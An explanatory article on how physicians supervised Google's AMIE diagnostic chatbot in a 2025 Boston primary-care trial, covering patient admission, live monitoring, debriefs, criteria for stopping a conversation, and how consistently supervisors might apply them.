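# Clinician supervision and safety-stopping rules in real-patient trials of diagnostic dialogue agents

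## Diagnostic dialogue agents and the Boston trial with real patients

A diagnostic dialogue agent is an AI system that questions a patient in conversation and suggests possible diagnoses. It chooses each question based on the answers so far, unlike a fixed questionnaire. Current agents run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Much of the evidence about these agents comes from tests with actors or written cases rather than real patients.

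Computer diagnosis is much older. INTERNIST-I, a program from the 1970s, could work through complex cases in internal medicine. Later programs such as DXplain and Isabel produced lists of possible diagnoses about as good as an expert consensus, but had little effect on patient care. Physicians used these programs after seeing the patient and typed in the findings themselves. A dialogue agent collects the findings itself, usually from someone without medical training, and may then show that person its list of possible diagnoses.

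When researchers first try a diagnostic dialogue agent on real patients, physicians supervise it under written rules for stopping a conversation, sending a patient to urgent care or pausing the trial. How often and why the physicians step in is some of the only direct evidence of how the agent performs with people who are actually ill. If they rarely step in, it may seem safe to remove them. The fullest test of that inference so far is a 2025 trial of Google's agent AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an academic hospital in Boston.

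### How AMIE conducts a conversation

The version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in the Boston trial ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google had not trained further for medicine. Its consulting manner came from written instructions and from the software around the model, which the developers adjusted using clinicians' feedback and practice conversations with AI-simulated patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a running record during the chat, with a summary of the patient, a working list of possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), the missing facts that would help tell them apart, and a draft plan of care. The system uses this record to guide its next question. The conversation passes through five phases, each with its own instructions.

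At intake, AMIE greets the patient, takes basic personal details and asks for the chief complaint, the problem that brought the patient in. It then takes a history without a script, generating each question from the working list and the gaps in the record. A patient who writes about chest pain when climbing stairs would therefore get different follow-up questions from one whose chest pain comes after meals.

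In the third phase, diagnostic validation, AMIE narrows the list by asking questions that help distinguish between the leading candidates, and revises the list if the answers do not fit. Before moving on, it summarises what the patient has written and invites corrections, which is the last chance to fix a misunderstanding before it affects what the patient reads about a possible illness.

Then AMIE delivers its assessment. In Boston it presented possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, as matters to discuss with the primary care provider (PCP), the physician or nurse practitioner the patient was about to see. If the patient asked, it also suggested next steps to raise at the visit. It drafted a full management plan, which the researchers kept for later scoring and did not show to patients or PCPs. The wrap-up phase lasts as long as the patient wants. AMIE checks that the patient has understood,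 answers further questions and in some cases changes its assessment. Because a new diagnosis can appear in the last minutes, a physician watching for safety must stay alert after AMIE has presented its list.

After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the research servers had become slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality. The trial's results therefore combine two models, with about fifty conversations each. This hardly matters for judging whether a clinic can run such a service, but it matters more for judging the safety of a particular system.

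### Why patient actors did not settle safety

Before Boston, AMIE's conversations had all been simulated. The main studies followed the format of the objective structured clinical examination, in which medical students interview trained actors who play set cases. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024), in *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation*, reported that AMIE had outscored board-certified PCPs on 52 of 58 measures, although the PCPs had to use text chat, which is not how they normally see patients. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which *Nature* published in June 2026, AMIE's care plans over several simulated visits were non-inferior to those of PCPs, meaning they were not worse by more than a set margin. Two months later, Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video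 consultation capabilities*, announced a version that holds live video consultations, again in simulated settings.

Tests with actors could not show that AMIE was safe with patients. An actor plays a written case, so the dangers in it are mostly the ones the writer thought of. Bad advice also cannot harm the actor and only lowers a score. Brodeur and colleagues point out that real patients differ in how they communicate, how well they understand health information and computers, how anxious they are and how urgent their problem is. Patients may also raise a different problem from the one they booked for, which an actor with a script does not do. In two of the 114 conversations that patients began in the group's own trial, the complaint in the appointment record did not match what the patient wanted to discuss. One matter related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, and the protocol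 excluded both.

The trial also gives a rough check on how well simulated results carry over to real patients. Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE's dialogue higher than raters had in the early simulated work, though the trial used a newer model. Brodeur and colleagues take this as a sign that simulated results carry over. Patients gave lower ratings than actors had, most clearly on trust. Fewer than half thought the system would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Simulation seems to have predicted the quality of AMIE's questions better than it predicted how patients would react to its answers, and those reactions are a large part of safety.

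### Why showing diagnoses carries more risk than taking a history

When an agent only collects a history, a clinician still draws every conclusion, and the PCP can ask the patient again if the agent misses a symptom or gets a date wrong. A list of possible diagnoses, however, goes directly to the patient, who may act on it before anyone has done an examination. If the list contains only harmless conditions, someone with a dangerous one could decide to wait. Patients are poorly equipped to catch such a mistake, since earlier research found that they cannot always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate.

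Listing a frightening possible diagnosis can harm a patient even when it is reasonable to include it. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, a news report on the trial's journal version, mentions one such case, in which AMIE listed a possible cancer, the patient became anxious, and a doctor later rated the conversation "somewhat harmful".

Other designs send the list of diagnoses to a clinician first. Google's researchers had tested, in simulation, a version of AMIE that ended the conversation after taking the history and gave its diagnoses and plan only to an overseeing physician. PreA, a history-taking agent tested in a randomized trial with 2,138 participants in China, generated reports with suggested diagnoses and tests. According to the October 2026 review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, specialists had these reports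 before they spoke with the patient. A clinician who reads the list first can drop a poor suggestion or choose how to raise an alarming one. The Boston researchers chose the riskier design, and they give that as a particular reason for having a physician watch every conversation.

### The Boston trial in outline

Karthikesalingam and Natarajan announced the partnership with the hospital in December 2024, promising that a doctor able to intervene would supervise AMIE at all times. The trial ran from April to November 2025 at Healthcare Associates, the hospital's primary care practice, which has about 40,000 patients. Its "urgent care" visits are appointments for a new complaint, and clinic staff had already judged that these patients did not need emergency care.

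Up to five days before the visit, each patient chatted by text with AMIE on a computer while a safety supervisor (a physician from the hospital) watched by video call. Research staff then sent the PCP the transcript and a summary generated by AMIE, and the patient saw the PCP as planned, in person or remotely. One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them attended the visit. The two who missed it saw their PCP later and were not harmed by the delay.

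Sending the transcript ahead prepared the PCP and gave a second clinician a chance to catch AMIE's mistakes. But in 16 of the 60 surveys that PCPs returned, the PCP had not managed to look at the transcript or the summary before the appointment.

Eight weeks after the visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's chart, including later test results, scans and specialist notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of the three then scored AMIE's list against it, accepting a very close diagnosis as a match. No test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so in those cases the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, sometimes about a complaint that had gone away. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, placing it in the top three in 75% and first in 56%. These figures don't measure how the other entries on the list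 affected patients.

The trial had a single arm, with no comparison group of similar patients who went to their visit without using AMIE. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, accept that the trial therefore cannot support quantitative claims of benefit over the clinic's usual care. The same must hold for harm, because any clinic that sees new complaints will have some missed diagnoses and some frightened patients even without a chatbot, and the trial has no baseline for either.

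Brodeur and colleagues released their results as a preprint in March 2026. *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October, and Schaekermann (2026) announced it for Google on the 8th in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The journal version reads as more guarded. Brodeur and colleagues call this kind of communication before a visit "safe and feasible" in the preprint, but in the *Lancet* text, as Hits Radio quotes it, they add that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

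Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. The registry entry, Beth Israel Lahey Health's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, lists the hospital's parent network as sponsor and "Industry" among the types of funder. Many of the authors work for Google and may own Alphabet stock. The supervisors were hospital physicians, which helps, but the study team was not fully separate from Google. Adam Rodman, a senior author from the hospital, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study and also helped to set the final diagnoses and score AMIE's lists. These ties are not evidence of bias, but they are a reason to want the larger, independent studies that Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs in Britain, called for when the *Lancet* paper came out. Google's own next step is a nationwide study of AI in real-world virtual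 care, which it announced alongside the *Nature* paper.

### Rules for one conversation and rules for the whole trial

A safety rule in a trial like this can act on one conversation or on the trial as a whole. In Boston, the rule for a single conversation told the supervisor to interrupt the chat if it met any of four criteria that the researchers had written in advance, potential for clinical harm among them. Such a rule can work within moments and protects the patient who is typing. It depends on one physician's judgement of one exchange. (The supervisors halted none of the 100 completed conversations.)

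The rule for the trial as a whole was a safety pause after the first ten patients. The researchers stopped recruiting until hospital staff had reviewed all the data, including transcripts, to make sure that the supervision was effective. They then resumed without changing the protocol. Such a pause can protect only later patients, and it can reveal faults that are hard to see in a single conversation. Seven physicians shared the supervision, averaging about fourteen conversations each. If AMIE had tended to leave out a question about blood-thinning drugs, each supervisor might have seen the omission two or three times and thought little of it, while someone reading all the transcripts would have seen a pattern.

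A stop in one conversation does not have to halt the trial. One of the four stopping criteria was a patient's request to end the session, and a patient may make that request for reasons unrelated to AMIE, such as having to collect a child from school.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Researchers often use the image of a loop to describe a clinician's position relative to an automated system. A clinician is *in the loop* when the agent's output takes effect only after the clinician has acted on it. For example, in the virtual urgent care service that Zeltzer and colleagues studied, an AI system takes the history and suggests a diagnosis and treatment. Licensed clinicians review the transcripts, and no prescription goes out without a physician's review.

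A clinician is *on the loop* when the agent acts without waiting for approval while the clinician watches and can step in. The supervisor was on the loop in the Boston conversations. AMIE's messages went straight to the patient's screen, where the supervisor and patient saw them at the same time.

When the clinician is *out of the loop*, no clinician supervises the conversation between the patient and the agent. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for the general public, is a current example. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a blog post from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a test in which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 variations each. They compared its 960 responses with the urgency levels that three physicians had assigned, and found significant limitations in how it directed patients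 with acute problems to the right level of care.

Brodeur and colleagues use the terms a little differently. They describe a human on the loop as something that later studies might make possible for suitable cases, which implies that they consider their own trial to be in the loop. Both descriptions can be right, because they apply to different steps. A PCP had to be involved before any patient in the trial got a test or treatment. But nobody reviewed AMIE's messages, including its list of diagnoses, before patients read them. A supervisor who saw a false or alarming message on the shared screen could stop the conversation and correct the message in the debrief with the patient straight afterwards, but the patient would already have read it.

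## Who was admitted and how a physician watched each conversation

In the Boston trial, a supervisor could react to a dangerous message only after it appeared on the patient's screen. Much of the protection therefore had to come from screening beforehand who could talk to AMIE. The researchers turned away some patients solely because a physician would have had no way to watch them chat.

### The rules for admission

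Clinic staff ruled out emergencies before the researchers considered any patients. The study's official title in the trial registry describes AMIE taking "an initial triage history", but the staff had already done the part of triage that matters most for safety. Brodeur and colleagues accept that an agent would need testing on unscreened patients before it could work on its own. The staff's judgement could also become outdated, because a patient might chat with AMIE five days before the visit, and a complaint that seemed harmless could get worse before anyone examined the patient.

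A research coordinator checked the clinic's urgent bookings every day against a further set of rules. The paper gives reasons for three of them. Constraints from the hospital's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, led the researchers to exclude patients known to be pregnant. They excluded mental-health complaints because the earlier simulated studies had not validated AMIE for psychiatric problems. They required a laptop or desktop computer, rather than a phone, because supervision depended on the patient sharing a screen over a video call while typing in the chat.

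The computer rule differs from the other exclusions because owning only a phone has no bearing on how well AMIE handles a sore throat. Pregnancy and mental illness are situations in which AMIE's advice might be worse or a mistake might do more harm. The computer rule kept out people whom the physician could not watch, and they would presumably be among the users of any later service that ran on phones.

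Patients also had to be adults who were established at the clinic, had English recorded as their primary language, had an active account on the clinic's online portal and had booked for a single complaint. The paper does not explain these rules. The researchers probably required a portal account because they sent invitations through the portal, and probably required established patients because they could look up the outcome in those patients' charts weeks later.

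The single-complaint rule probably made AMIE's task easier, because AMIE less often had to work out whether two complaints had the same cause. For example, someone with a cough and a newly swollen calf may have two minor problems, or a blood clot that has travelled from the leg to the lungs. Patients could still mention other symptoms during the chat, and AMIE asked about them.

The eligibility list in the trial's registry entry is shorter and omits the criteria about the portal, the computer and the single complaint. It excludes follow-up visits and visits to establish care with the clinic, so the trial covered only new problems. It also excludes visits *related to* pregnancy, whereas the paper excludes pregnant patients. A pregnant woman with a twisted ankle could have joined under the registry's rule but not the paper's. The paper's stricter rule is safer for participants, but it means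 the trial provides no evidence on how AMIE handles ordinary complaints in pregnant patients, for whom many common drugs are unsuitable.

### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

Eligible patients received an information sheet that set out the risks and explained that refusing would not affect their care. A member of the research team then phoned them. The researchers offered $25 for the conversation and another $25 for an optional interview, and raised the payments to $50 midway through because recruitment was slow.

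The researchers planned to stop the trial at 200 signed consents or 100 full conversations, whichever came first. The registry entry had instead described recruiting 100 to 200 patients and continuing until "saturation of different diagnoses", meaning roughly that new patients were no longer bringing new kinds of illness. That rule would have been more useful for studying safety, because a trial that stops at 100 conversations may end before it includes a patient with an uncommon and dangerous illness.

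| Stage | Number | Losses before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled during the study | 1,452 | Ineligible patients, and patients who did not agree to take part |
| Patients who agreed by phone | 140 | 20 did not finish the consent form; 6 finished it but did not turn up for the chat |
| Patients who began a conversation | 114 | 7 protocol deviations or technical problems on the patient's side; 5 system failures; 2 excluded complaints that came to light in the chat |
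| Patients who completed a conversation | 100 | 1 was outside Massachusetts at the time of a remote visit, which state law did not allow; 1 had recovered |
| Patients in the analysis | 98 | |

Brodeur and colleagues count about 10% of the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits as enrolled, which matches the 140 patients who agreed by phone. The 100 who finished a conversation are about 7% of the visits. Neither figure measures willingness to use a chatbot, because the total includes ineligible patients.

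Fourteen of the 114 conversations that began did not reach the end. The largest group, of seven, combines departures from the protocol and problems with the patient's own equipment. Brodeur and colleagues separately report device problems in roughly 7% of enrolled patients, which would account for all seven and leave little room for protocol departures. They think even this figure understates the difficulty, since they had already turned away people without a suitable computer.

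The system failed in five conversations, a little over 4% of those that began. In the Boston feasibility study, which ran on slow research servers, these failures may have been only an engineering nuisance, and a physician was already on the call when they happened. In unsupervised use they would also be a safety problem. A patient who describes chest pain and gets no reply may assume that nothing is urgent, or may give up and wait for the appointment.

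In the last two conversations, the booked complaint turned out not to be the real one. Screening had failed because the coordinator relied on the reason for the visit in the patient's chart. People may prefer not to mention pregnancy or mental health when they book, so the mismatch is not very surprising. Two in 114 is just under 2%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from a fraction of one per cent to about 6%. A clinic that used such an agent for all its urgent visits should expect some patients to get past any filter based on the booking. If no physician is watching, the agent has to recognise the excluded subject by itself and hand the patient over.

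### Younger than the clinic's usual patients

The patients in the analysis were younger than the clinic's urgent care patients as a whole. Brodeur and colleagues report that people over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits in the period. Among the 98 participants, 51% were under 50, 39% were 50 or older, and 10% did not give an age. Even if everyone in the last two groups was over 60, they would make up only 49% of participants, and the real share must be a good deal lower.

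The two groups were otherwise similar. Women made up 68% of participants and 74% of urgent visits, and White patients made up 49% and 52%. Brodeur and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the results may generalise. That seems optimistic, because age is the characteristic most closely tied to risk here. Older patients tend to have more illnesses and take more drugs, so AMIE has more to ask about and more chances to miss something. Their vague complaints also more often have a serious cause.

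Participants varied in how much they used chatbots. In the survey before the chat, 38% reported using them less than once a month or never, and 37% reported using them several times a week. About a quarter had already asked one about their own health. Fewer than half gave themselves the top score for technical skill, and 55% were extremely confident about filling in medical forms without help. However, all of them had agreed by phone to be watched while they typed to a chatbot about their symptoms, and had then managed to get connected. The results therefore probably include few people who would dislike being watched this way or would struggle to explain themselves in writing.

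### What the supervisor did during the chat

Each session began with a video call between the patient and a safety supervisor, a board-certified internist from the hospital. The supervisors had completed safety training on the four criteria for stopping a conversation and an accompanying safety plan. The patient logged in to AMIE with a username and password created for the study, shared their screen and started to type.

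At that point the supervisor switched off the camera and microphone. The patient saw only the chat but knew that a physician was following it. Hiding the physician made the exchange more like ordinary use of a chatbot, since the patient could not glance at a doctor's face to see whether an answer was sensible. But Brodeur and colleagues suggest that patients who know somebody is watching may behave differently, and in particular may be less inclined to challenge the agent with things they have read on the internet. Such challenges can push a language model towards worse advice.

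The supervisor watched one patient at a time, for the whole conversation. The patient shared their screen, so the supervisor could see the exchange as the patient saw it, including its pace. In principle, this shows more than a transcript does. If a patient typed that the pain spread to the left arm, then deleted it and sent something milder, the deleted words would have appeared on the shared screen but not in the text the PCP received.

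When an error met none of the stop criteria, the protocol called for a conversation with the patient immediately after the chat. Leaving small errors until then let the researchers see how AMIE performed without constant correction. However, a patient could remain misinformed for the rest of the session, even though the supervisor had noticed the error, and this could affect their answers to AMIE's later questions.

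### The debrief

When the chat ended, the supervisor came back on the same video call for the debrief. The supervisor was told to address any concerns, clarify what was unclear and correct any errors, including hallucinations (statements that a language model makes up). A patient who had just read a list of possible diagnoses could therefore ask a physician about it within minutes, when they might otherwise have waited up to five days to see the PCP.

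Every patient was due to have a debrief after AMIE had finished, whether or not anything had gone wrong. That makes the debrief a much larger part of the safety arrangement than the power to interrupt. Hits Radio quotes Victoria Tzortziou Brown of the Royal College of GPs making a similar point about the *Lancet* paper. She noted that the patients had been watched and had also spoken to the supervising doctor afterwards, and concluded that the study cannot establish how safe the approach would be without that level of oversight.

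The debrief also complicates the trial's findings on patients' opinions. Brodeur and colleagues measured attitudes towards AI before and after the chat and found a clear improvement. But patients filled in the second survey after the debrief, in which a physician answered their questions and corrected any mistakes. The physician may therefore account for some of the improvement, and for some of patients' ratings of how well AMIE handled their concerns. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a survey between the chat and the debrief, which would have made worried patients fill in a form before talking to the physician.

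Corrections made in the debrief went to the patient but may not have reached anyone else. Brodeur and colleagues do not describe any note from the supervisor accompanying the transcript and summary that the PCP received. If AMIE had recorded the wrong dose of a drug and the supervisor had corrected it only with the patient, the PCP would still have had the wrong dose in writing, and would have learned of the error only by checking or from the patient. A short written note from the supervisor would inform the PCP of such corrections with little extra work.

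Immediately after each conversation, the supervisor completed a brief survey recording whether there had been a safety interruption and, if so, what type. The registry entry listed these interruptions among the study's main outcomes, with a count for each of the four criteria and a description of the error involved. Supervisors completed all of their surveys and PCPs completed 61% of theirs, so the record of interruptions is complete but the record of PCPs' opinions is not. As the paper describes it, though, the supervisors' survey covered interruptions, not every small error that a supervisor noticed and cleared up in the debrief.

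### Keeping the roles apart

The supervisor was never the PCP who later saw the patient, because a physician who expects to examine the patient in a few days may let a doubtful answer pass, assuming there will be time to sort it out. Separating the roles also meant that two clinicians looked at each case independently, although the PCP at the urgent visit was not always the patient's regular one.

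Of the 100 patients who completed a conversation, 62 were due to see an attending physician (a fully qualified senior doctor), 12 a nurse practitioner and 26 a resident (a doctor still in training). Residents had to settle their plans with an attending, but the research staff sent the transcript only to the resident, because residents at this clinic may report to several attendings and there was no way to predict which. The attending would have known what AMIE had written only if the resident passed it on.

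Eight board-certified internists rated the quality of the conversations from the transcripts. Three of them rated each case, and the researchers used the middle rating. Some of the internists had also worked as supervisors. The researchers did not let them rate conversations they had supervised, so no physician judged their own decision to let a chat run to its end.

The groups of supervisors and raters overlapped. A supervisor could not rate their own conversation but could rate a colleague's, after the same training and the same experience of watching AMIE mostly do well. The initials of all eight panel members match names on the paper's author list, so at least some of the supervisors were also authors. The trial's registry entry calls the supervisor "an independent physician", which is accurate for the patient's care but only partly accurate for the study. Having an outside physician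 read a sample of transcripts would have been a useful check.

The hospital and Google were more strictly separated in the handling of patients' data. Hospital physicians did all the live monitoring, and the hospital stored the transcripts. A staff member there removed identifying details by hand before Google received anything for analysis. Adam Rodman then checked the de-identified transcripts, which contained AMIE's lists of diagnoses. He also sat on the panel that was supposed to settle each final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. He would have been blinded only if he settled a patient's diagnosis before checking that patient's transcript, and the methods section of Brodeur and colleagues does not give the order.

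### What the supervisors thought of the work

After the trial, the researchers invited all seven supervisors to an interview, and five accepted. The questions covered safety, the burden of watching in real time, and the technical obstacles that patients met. The researchers used interview notes to group the answers into themes, so the results show the kinds of points the supervisors raised but not how many of the five held each view. The two supervisors who were not interviewed may have been the least satisfied.

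Most of the difficulty came before the first message. Patients had trouble with the study-specific usernames and passwords and with browser permissions for the microphone and screen sharing, and some needed someone to talk them through the setup. Much of this trouble came from the supervision, which required a video call and a shared screen. An unsupervised agent opened from the clinic's own portal would need neither, but no physician would be on the line to notice that a patient was stuck.

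Once connected, patients started quickly, and the conversations needed little help. The supervisors described their role as mostly observation. They found AMIE thorough, thought its follow-up questions appropriate, and liked how it brought rambling accounts back to the important details. Its assessment of a case generally agreed with theirs. These impressions are encouraging, but the supervisors' task was to watch silently for problems they seldom found, and attention tends to drift during such work.

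Brodeur and colleagues report that the supervisors saw AMIE as a "resident-level" tool that works best with clear supervision. The PCPs, who saw only the transcript and summary, compared these with the work of a third-year medical student. Both residents and students work under a senior doctor in a teaching hospital, but only residents have a medical degree. The supervisors' comparison may be more favorable partly because they watched AMIE adjust its questions to a patient's answers.

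The supervisors also worried about wider use. They were concerned about how accurately AMIE would judge urgent cases, whether it might feed a patient's health anxiety by taking every fear seriously, and how long its lists became when a case was complicated. They warned that patients and clinicians might rely on it too much, and that a PCP who reads AMIE's list first may find it hard to think beyond it. The paper presents the safety worries as hypothetical, but the one about anxiety is more than that, because a patient became anxious after AMIE listed a possible cancer.

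Older patients often needed long sessions because some typed slowly and many had long drug lists and complicated histories for AMIE to cover. Live supervision requires one physician per patient from login to debrief, so longer sessions use more physician time. Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement resource-intensive but argue that it can serve as a gold standard for overseeing what a language model tells patients.

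If each session took half an hour of the supervisor's time, a figure chosen purely for illustration that includes set-up and debrief, a hundred sessions would take 50 physician-hours, which is manageable for a research project. Covering all 1,452 urgent visits in the same eight months would have taken 726 hours, or about 21 hours a week. That is roughly half of a full-time physician's job, at a clinic that wants the agent partly because physicians are short of time. The true figure for the whole clinic would probably be higher than the trial's sessions suggest, because more than half of its urgent visits are by people over 60.

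## When a supervisor must stop a conversation

A supervisor in Boston who saw something worrying on the screen could leave it for the debrief, speak to the patient during the chat, or end the chat. Brodeur and colleagues wrote criteria only for ending it. Any one of four was enough: immediate concern for harm to self or others, significant emotional distress related to the AI interaction, potential for clinical harm, or the patient's explicit request to end the session.

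### What each criterion covers

Concern about harm to self or others depends more on the patient's state of mind than on anything AMIE does. The usual trigger would be a message from the patient, such as a plan to take an overdose or a threat against a partner. The supervisor decides whether the concern is immediate. Explicit statements require little judgment, but hints are harder to interpret. A man with a bad back who types that he can't go on like this may be talking about the pain or about suicide, and a supervisor who has never met him has to guess or join the conversation and ask. The researchers had excluded mental-health complaints, so they probably expected few stops of this kind.

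Stopping a conversation for distress requires that the patient show significant distress related to the AI interaction. The supervisor judges this mostly from what the patient types. A long pause may mean that the patient is afraid or has gone to find a pill bottle, and patients who go quiet when frightened may show no sign of distress. The cause is the hardest part to judge, because a patient discussing symptoms may be upset about being ill rather than about the AI interaction.

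The clinical-harm criterion, "potential for clinical harm identified by the supervisor based on the conversation", is the broadest. It can cover a false statement by AMIE, a question AMIE failed to ask, or a correct sentence that the patient has plainly misread. Almost any medical statement has some potential for harm, and the criterion sets no threshold, so the supervisor has to decide how much is too much. The supervisor also has only the conversation as evidence. If a patient takes a blood thinner and doesn't mention it, a comment from AMIE that ibuprofen might help will look harmless to the supervisor.

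The supervisor must stop the session when a patient explicitly asks to end it, which requires almost no judgment. This criterion protects the patient's right to withdraw from research. Such stops would be weak evidence about AMIE's safety, since patients may leave for reasons unrelated to AMIE. Unless the supervisor records the reason, these stops can't be distinguished from those where AMIE's questions alarmed the patient. The criterion doesn't cover patients who lose interest and type one-word answers until the chat ends, because they never explicitly ask to stop.

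A single total of safety stops would therefore combine those caused by AMIE's mistakes with those caused by a patient's distress or wish to leave. The separate counts planned in the trial's registry entry would have kept these apart. The counts were to come with a description of the "type of error", but that only really fits the clinical-harm criterion, because a patient can be in despair or want to go home without AMIE having made an error.

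### Stopping a chat and speaking during it

A safety stop halts a conversation that has met a written criterion. A supervisor remark is a correction, question or addition that does not halt it. The two are easy to confuse, and the trial's documents do not clearly separate them. The registry entry names the outcome "Chat terminations" but defines it as the number of interruptions by the supervisor in response to safety concerns.

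Suppose a supervisor interrupts to ask whether a patient's chest pain spreads to the arm, hears that it does not, and lets AMIE continue. This meets the registry's definition of the outcome because the supervisor interrupted over a safety concern, but it does not fit the outcome's name because nobody terminated the chat. Brodeur and colleagues count terminations. They separately report that supervisors made remarks to patients during or at the end of some chats, including at least one about a possible emergency, and they do not treat these remarks as stops.

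The researchers wrote no criteria for what counts as a remark, so the number depends on the definition used. The preprint reports three. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which describes the journal version, says physicians corrected or added to "as many as six" chats.

A chat could also end early without being a safety stop. The two patients whose complaints turned out to be excluded left the trial under its admission rules. One of them had raised a mental-health matter, which another protocol might have counted as a safety stop. If a patient struggled with screen sharing and then asked to give up, that would be an explicit request to end the session, but the paper would probably list it among the technical problems.

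### Why the researchers kept the criteria broad

Brodeur and colleagues explain that they deliberately made the criteria broad enough to cover many kinds of safety concern. There is a strong case for this in a first trial with real patients, because a list of specific dangers contains only those its writers foresaw. Tests with actors had the same weakness. For instance, a list of dangerous symptoms would not cover AMIE telling a diabetic patient in passing that she could skip her insulin on the morning of the visit, though any internist would recognise the danger. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam compare the oversight to the way doctors supervise clinicians in training, and senior doctors also use their judgement to decide when to step in.

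Supervisors may disagree about when to stop a conversation. If AMIE leaves a serious illness off its list of possible diagnoses, one supervisor may stop the chat while another waits for the debrief. A strict supervisor and a lenient one among the seven in Boston could therefore have produced different numbers of stops for the same agent. Comparing trials is even harder, because an agent stopped five times by strict supervisors could be safer than one never stopped by lenient supervisors.

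Broad criteria for stopping a conversation were probably right for protecting the patients in the trial. But the researchers also used the number of stops as one of the main outcomes, and loose criteria are a weakness for that purpose.

Some other chatbot studies have used definitions that are easier to apply consistently. *A Guideline-Concordant Chatbot Framework for Structured Colorectal Cancer Screening* describes a chatbot that collects information about a person's risk of bowel cancer and recommends screening. A trained physician was present at each conversation but did not intervene in the chatbot's replies. Expert reviewers classed a recommendation as unsafe or inappropriate if it conflicted with established screening guidelines, or if they judged that it could interfere with proper screening or follow-up.

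Two reviewers can check the first part of that definition against the same guideline, and the second part allows for unexpected problems. The definition suits a screening chatbot because guidelines specify much of what it should recommend. No single guideline covers every new complaint a patient might bring to AMIE, so the Boston researchers could not simply have copied the definition.

*Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* is a trial protocol for patients who have had a blocked heart artery reopened. The research team reads the system's logs every day, but the system cannot alert staff in real time. The researchers give patients a list of situations in which they should contact their doctor or emergency services rather than rely on the system's answers, including chest pain, fainting, severe shortness of breath and thoughts of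 suicide. The list is concrete, but patients have to apply it themselves, and it includes "rapid clinical deterioration", which they may not recognise in themselves.

The same transcript can also produce different counts in different studies. In *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of an AI Chatbot-Based Psychosocial Self-Management Program*, a feasibility study with women experiencing infertility, researchers counted as an adverse event any safety incident that a participant reported, including inappropriate replies from the model. They also counted every escalation under their safety procedure. One clumsy reply could therefore enter that study's safety results, while in Boston it might have led only to a remark, or to a correction in the debrief that nobody counted.

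### Would two supervisors stop the same conversation?

In the main text of their paper, Brodeur and colleagues report no measure of agreement between supervisors. Only one supervisor watched each conversation, so they could not measure agreement directly.

The nearest evidence comes from the internists who rated the transcripts afterwards, three to a conversation. The lowest point on their scale for patient welfare described an AI that causes discomfort and jeopardises the patient's safety. The median rating was "very favorable" for 96 of the 98 conversations, "favorable" for one and "neutral" for one. But a median can hide disagreement, since a conversation would still count among the 96 if two internists gave it the top mark and the third gave it the bottom one. Publishing all three ratings would show how far physicians agree about safety when they read the same chat, though judging a finished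 transcript is easier than deciding whether to interrupt a live conversation.

In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health*, a study approved by an ethics committee at the Charité hospital in Berlin, two members of the research team read anonymised transcripts twice a week to look for missed risks and inappropriate replies. The team did not formally measure how often the safety arrangements raised a false alarm or missed a real danger.

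Measuring agreement is awkward when stops are rare. Suppose two supervisors read the same 100 transcripts and each would stop two of them, but not the same two. They agree on 96 of the 100, which sounds excellent, yet they have not agreed on a single stop. A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement, here 0.96, and E is the agreement expected by chance. The chance that both supervisors stop a given conversation is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, and the chance that both let it continue is 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.9604. E is their sum, 0.9608, so kappa is about −0.02, which means the supervisors agree no better than chance. If neither supervisor would stop any of the 100 conversations, A and E both equal 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

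A second reading of the Boston transcripts might not show whether supervisors agree on when to stop a conversation, because there may be no borderline cases among them. Researchers would do better to assemble borderline transcripts, some of them invented, and ask every supervisor where they would stop. Supervisors could then discuss their disagreements in training. This should bring their judgments closer together while keeping the broad criterion for dangers that nobody foresaw.

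### Stopping as a threshold

A supervisor should stop a chat when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the patient comes to harm if the chat continues, *H* is the harm that stopping would avert, and *C* is the harm that stopping would cause. Equivalently, the supervisor should stop when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. Nobody can calculate this accurately while watching a chat, but the formula helps to separate the reasons supervisors disagree about a stop. One may think harm is more likely if the chat continues, while another thinks interrupting would do the patient more harm.

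In an invented example, AMIE tells a patient that two of her medicines are safe together, but the supervisor suspects that they are not. The supervisor estimates a 10% chance of harm and rates that harm at 40 points on an arbitrary scale. Stopping would embarrass the patient and give the PCP an incomplete history, which together count as 2 points of harm. If there were no debrief, the expected harm from continuing would be 0.1 × 40 = 4 points. That is more than 2, so the supervisor should stop. Any chance of harm above 5% would justify stopping.

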